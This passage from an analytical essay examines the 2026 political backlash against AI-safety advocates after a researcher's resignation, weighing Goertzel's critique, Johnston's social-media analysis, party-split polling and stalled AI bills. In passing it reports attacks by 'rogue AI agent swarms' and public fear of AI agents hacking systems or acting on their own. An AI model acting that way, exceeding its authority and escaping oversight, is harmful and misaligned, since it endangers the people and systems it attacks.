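The most detailed attack on Coxon's independence came from Ben Goertzel, a transhumanist who helped popularise the term AGI and has spent decades trying to build it. In *Jacob Coxon and the Effective-Altruism Media-Hacking Playbook* (Goertzel, 2026), published on 15 September, he argued that the press had told the story backwards. In his account, Coxon was a "long-time AGI doomer" who entered the industry and then chose his moment, rather than a programmer whose work had alarmed him.

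Goertzel's evidence is biographical. In 2021 Coxon was a fellow at Newspeak House, a London "college of political technology" that had reportedly received money from two effective altruist funds. In 2022 he received a $20,159 scholarship from Good Ventures, the foundation of Moskovitz and his wife, according to the Capital Research Center, a conservative group that investigates charities. Goertzel admits the exact sum is "online gossip at this point", because the records no longer seem to be public. 80,000 Hours has long told people to take jobs at leading AI companies and change them from within. Coxon also told *Time* that he hoped to do public work similar to that of the AI Futures Project.

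If the biography is right, Coxon feared AI before he worked on it, which weakens his testimony. His fear would not have come from the work, and his estimate of the danger would probably share errors with the estimates of the people he learned from. But Coxon also described how two companies behave under competition, which he saw for himself and which Hubinger partly confirmed.

Goertzel has much less evidence for a "playbook". He infers coordination from the timing, and the 80,000 Hours advice he cites is public and concerns which job to take, not how to resign from one. He is fairer to Coxon than the title suggests. He calls Coxon's fear "heartfelt" and his technical record excellent, but objects to the ideology. His essay weakens the claim that transhumanism and AI safety are one sect, since in it a leading transhumanist accuses AI safety of being an organised ideological group.

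### Who spread the attack

Tyler Johnston tried to find out whether the backlash was spontaneous. He is an advocate himself and founded the Midas Project, a watchdog group that campaigns for oversight of AI companies. In *Who is behind the AI safety backlash?* (Johnston, 2026), he describes using AI tools and keyword searches to collect more than 10,000 posts from X and identify dozens of accounts that promoted the attack. He sorted the posts into nine lines of argument, which included calling effective altruism a "doomer cult", linking AI safety to the "woke left", and attacking METR. Another was the ordinary policy argument that existing liability law made new regulation unnecessary.

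All nine had circulated before Coxon's resignation, and each spiked after it. The most active accounts included the White House, Andreessen's investment firm, the *All-In* podcast and political groups such as Leading the Future, the committee that had campaigned against Alex Bores. Johnston also found many posts from people with no known ties to the industry, including a few on the left who think companies exaggerate the danger to advertise their products.

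This is decent evidence that people with money in AI amplified the attack, but weaker evidence of a coordinated campaign. Johnston selected accounts because they were promoting these arguments, so his sample can't show what share of the whole debate came from them. We would also expect a sudden burst of posts if many people reacted separately to the biggest AI story of the year. He had no comparison group of AI safety accounts, which would presumably have shown a similar burst and a similar network of shared funders. He grants that well-funded groups promote fear of AI too, and says the accusation fits both sides.

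Johnston thought the effort was working "in many ways", and pointed to politicians and the White House. Two days earlier Forlini had written that anti-AI sentiment seemed to have grown since the campaign began.

### What the polls can and cannot measure

Forlini's evidence was a *Politico* poll in which 63 per cent of Americans saw at least a moderate risk that AI would destroy humanity. But The Express Tribune's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026) reported the result on 16 September, two days after Trump's post. Most of the interviews probably took place before the campaign could have reached anyone, so the poll is closer to a baseline than to a measure of the campaign's effect.

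Several surveys of opinion on AI predate the campaign. A July report from the University of Wisconsin–Madison (2026) found Republicans and Democrats almost equally likely to think AI risky for society. *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* (Jain, 2026) reports on a poll of 3,008 registered voters. *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive* (Roser, 2026) collects random-sample surveys, including one the Pew Research Center ran in June.

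YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026), Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) and ABC News' *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers* (2026) cover the weeks afterwards.

| When asked (2026) | Pollster | Answer counted | All | Democrats | Independents | Republicans |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
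| 29 May–3 June | The Argument | AI is likely to make humanity extinct | 27% | – | – | – |
| 22–28 June | Pew | More concerned than excited about AI | 52% | 56% | – | 49% |
| Reported in July | Wisconsin | AI is at least somewhat risky for society | – | 85% | 87% | 84% |
| 18–21 September | Economist/YouGov | AI's risks are very serious | – | 53% | 45% | 29% |
| Released 30 September | Quinnipiac | Concerned that AI could threaten human survival | 73% | – | – | – |
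| 9–13 October | ABC/Post/Ipsos | High risk that AI causes human extinction | 33% | 40% | 34% | 24% |

Each row is based on a different question, so subtracting one figure from another would be a mistake. A person can think extinction fairly unlikely and still be concerned about it, which is probably why Quinnipiac's figure is more than twice as high as the October one. Quinnipiac did repeat one question, about AI's effect on people's day-to-day lives, but it has little to do with extinction. In March 55 per cent expected more harm than good, and in September 53 per cent did, which is no real change.

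Public support for AI regulation was very high after the campaign began. In Quinnipiac's September poll, 86 per cent favoured making companies meet independent safety standards even if this slowed development, and 9 per cent opposed it. Thirty per cent wanted companies to stop developing powerful systems until someone could evaluate their safety, and another 47 per cent wanted them to slow down. According to International Business Times' *Almost Three In Four of Americans Fear AI Could Threaten Human Survival* (2026), 81 per cent put safety ahead of leading in innovation. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) found that most people wanted to slow AI but not stop it, and Scripps News' *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (2026) reported that 64 per cent held that view in October. If the campaign was meant to turn the public against regulation, it had not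 succeeded within a month.

It may still have reduced support below what it would otherwise have been. The hacking incidents and the company heads' warnings pushed concern up just as the administration tried to push it down, and a national average records only the net result. Party figures offer a rough way around this. Suppose the news affected both parties equally, and only Republicans listened to the White House. The campaign's effect would then be

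change among Republicans − change among Democrats.

Nobody seems to have published answers by party to the same question about extinction from before and after the campaign. The nearest earlier match is YouGov's *Vast majorities of Democrats and Republicans are concerned about technology's effect*, in which 46 per cent of Democrats and 37 per cent of Republicans worried that some technology would end the human race. The October poll's figures were 40 and 24 per cent. If the two questions are treated as the same, concern fell by 13 percentage points among Republicans and six among Democrats, a difference of seven points. But the earlier survey asked about any technology and counted people who were only somewhat concerned, while the October poll counted only those who saw a high risk. These differences between the polls could account for all seven points.

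The assumptions are doubtful as well. Democratic politicians led the calls for action, so Democratic voters may have changed their views in response. Pew had also found a seven-point gap between the parties in June, before Coxon resigned. Republicans' views were already changing too. Gallup (2026) reported that their trust on AI had fallen from 41 to 35 per cent in a year, the largest drop of any political group, although they were still the most trusting. The gaps of 24 points in September and 16 in October are therefore consistent with an effect on Republicans but do not establish one.

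Even a clear effect on Republicans would not show that the label caused it, because Trump also told them that the danger was a hoax. Only one or two per cent of Americans could explain effective altruism in 2025, so his denial, which people could understand without knowing about the movement, probably influenced more of them than the slogan did. None of the published results above measures opinion of effective altruism itself, and Singer cites majority support without a comparison from before the attack.

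The October poll suggests that recent news about hacking did influence people. Seventy-three per cent, including majorities of both parties, saw a high risk that AI would hack secure computer systems, more than twice the share who saw a high risk of extinction. Quinnipiac also found that 52 per cent worried more about people using AI to do harm, while 33 per cent worried more about AI agents acting on their own. Much of the public's concern was therefore about something other than Coxon's main fear, and discrediting effective altruists would do little to reduce it.

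### Congress and the president after September

Members of both parties kept sponsoring AI bills after the campaign began. On 15 September, the day after Trump's post, Solender reported that Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, were pressing their leaders for a vote on a bill to create a federal programme to assess and monitor AI systems. In their letter, the senators relied on the recent attacks by "rogue AI agent swarms" and said that industry-led evaluations were not enough, an argument that is hard to answer by criticising effective altruists' views on unrelated subjects such as shrimp.

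In the House, the Democrat Lori Trahan and the Republican Jay Obernolte were promoting the Frontier Act, a broader bill on AI regulation. The Democrat Ted Lieu and the Republican Nathaniel Moran had a bill to require a human-operated "kill switch". Lieu also proposed creating a bipartisan committee on AI if Democrats won the House.

None of the bills got a quick vote. Mike Johnson, the Republican Speaker, indicated that the House would do nothing about AI before a six-week recess that lasted until after the election, and said Congress should "not smother American innovation". He could delay the bills regardless of what most voters or some of his own members wanted. His stated reason was economic, and he gave it on 13 September, before the Pentagon's slogan and the memo appeared, so neither can have caused it.

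Democrats then won control of Congress, according to The Economist/YouGov (2026). The new members do not take their seats until January 2027, and bills that have not passed by then lapse. Neither the Hawley–Blumenthal bill nor the Frontier Act appears to have become law by early December. The election result is weak evidence about the attack on effective altruism, because voters had many other reasons to oppose the president's party. In Jain's June poll, only 6 per cent of voters named AI as one of their two most important issues. That may have changed. Johnston cites Blue Rose Research polling suggesting that AI's importance to the public rose more in one week of September than in the previous year.

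Trump softened his position but did not reverse it. On 29 September he met the heads of several technology companies at the White House and said they had signed a "constitution" to police themselves (ABC News). In early October he announced an AI task force, the "Super Intelligence Force", under the director of national intelligence. In early November he told an interviewer that he didn't "mind guardrails" as long as they did not leave the country far behind China (Reuters, *Trump says AI risks can be managed*, 2026). On 19 November he told foreign leaders that AI's "bad elements" needed careful management but that his government opposed "any form of robust regulation" (Bloomberg, *Trump warns against robust regulations*, 2026).

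The task force for managing the danger suggests that Trump did not believe the danger was entirely a hoax. The incidents, the company heads and the polls could all have contributed to the change. International Business Times' *2 in 3 Americans Disapprove of How Trump is Handling AI* (2026) appeared two weeks before the election. Trump still opposed strict rules, as he had long before he had any reason to mention effective altruism.

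### Officials and the public

Reactions divided only partly between the elite and the public. The White House, the Pentagon and some investors attacked the movement, while large majorities of the public wanted safety standards. But the Republicans who sponsored AI bills also belong to the political elite, as do critics on the left such as Wimbish and Dayen. Wimbish and Dayen called the reaction to Coxon "mass panic", suspected that Anthropic and OpenAI wanted a slowdown because they were spending too much money, and thought that existing laws were enough. A Democratic donor with a stake in an AI company told Curi and Caputo that what effective altruists believe is "crazy" and "dangerous".

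Seventy-four per cent of Quinnipiac's respondents had little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies, yet most shared those leaders' stated concern about human survival. This fits the earlier experiments in which people distrusted a messenger without turning against the policy. It also suggests that attacking Amodei's character has a limited effect on public support for regulation, since that support never depended on trusting him.

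A reputation for oddity matters more when one person decides whether to listen. Months before the memo, some Anthropic staff asked about arranging a meeting between Amodei and Trump. White House officials advised against it, and one later explained to Curi and Caputo that "Dario's a little too weird" for the president.
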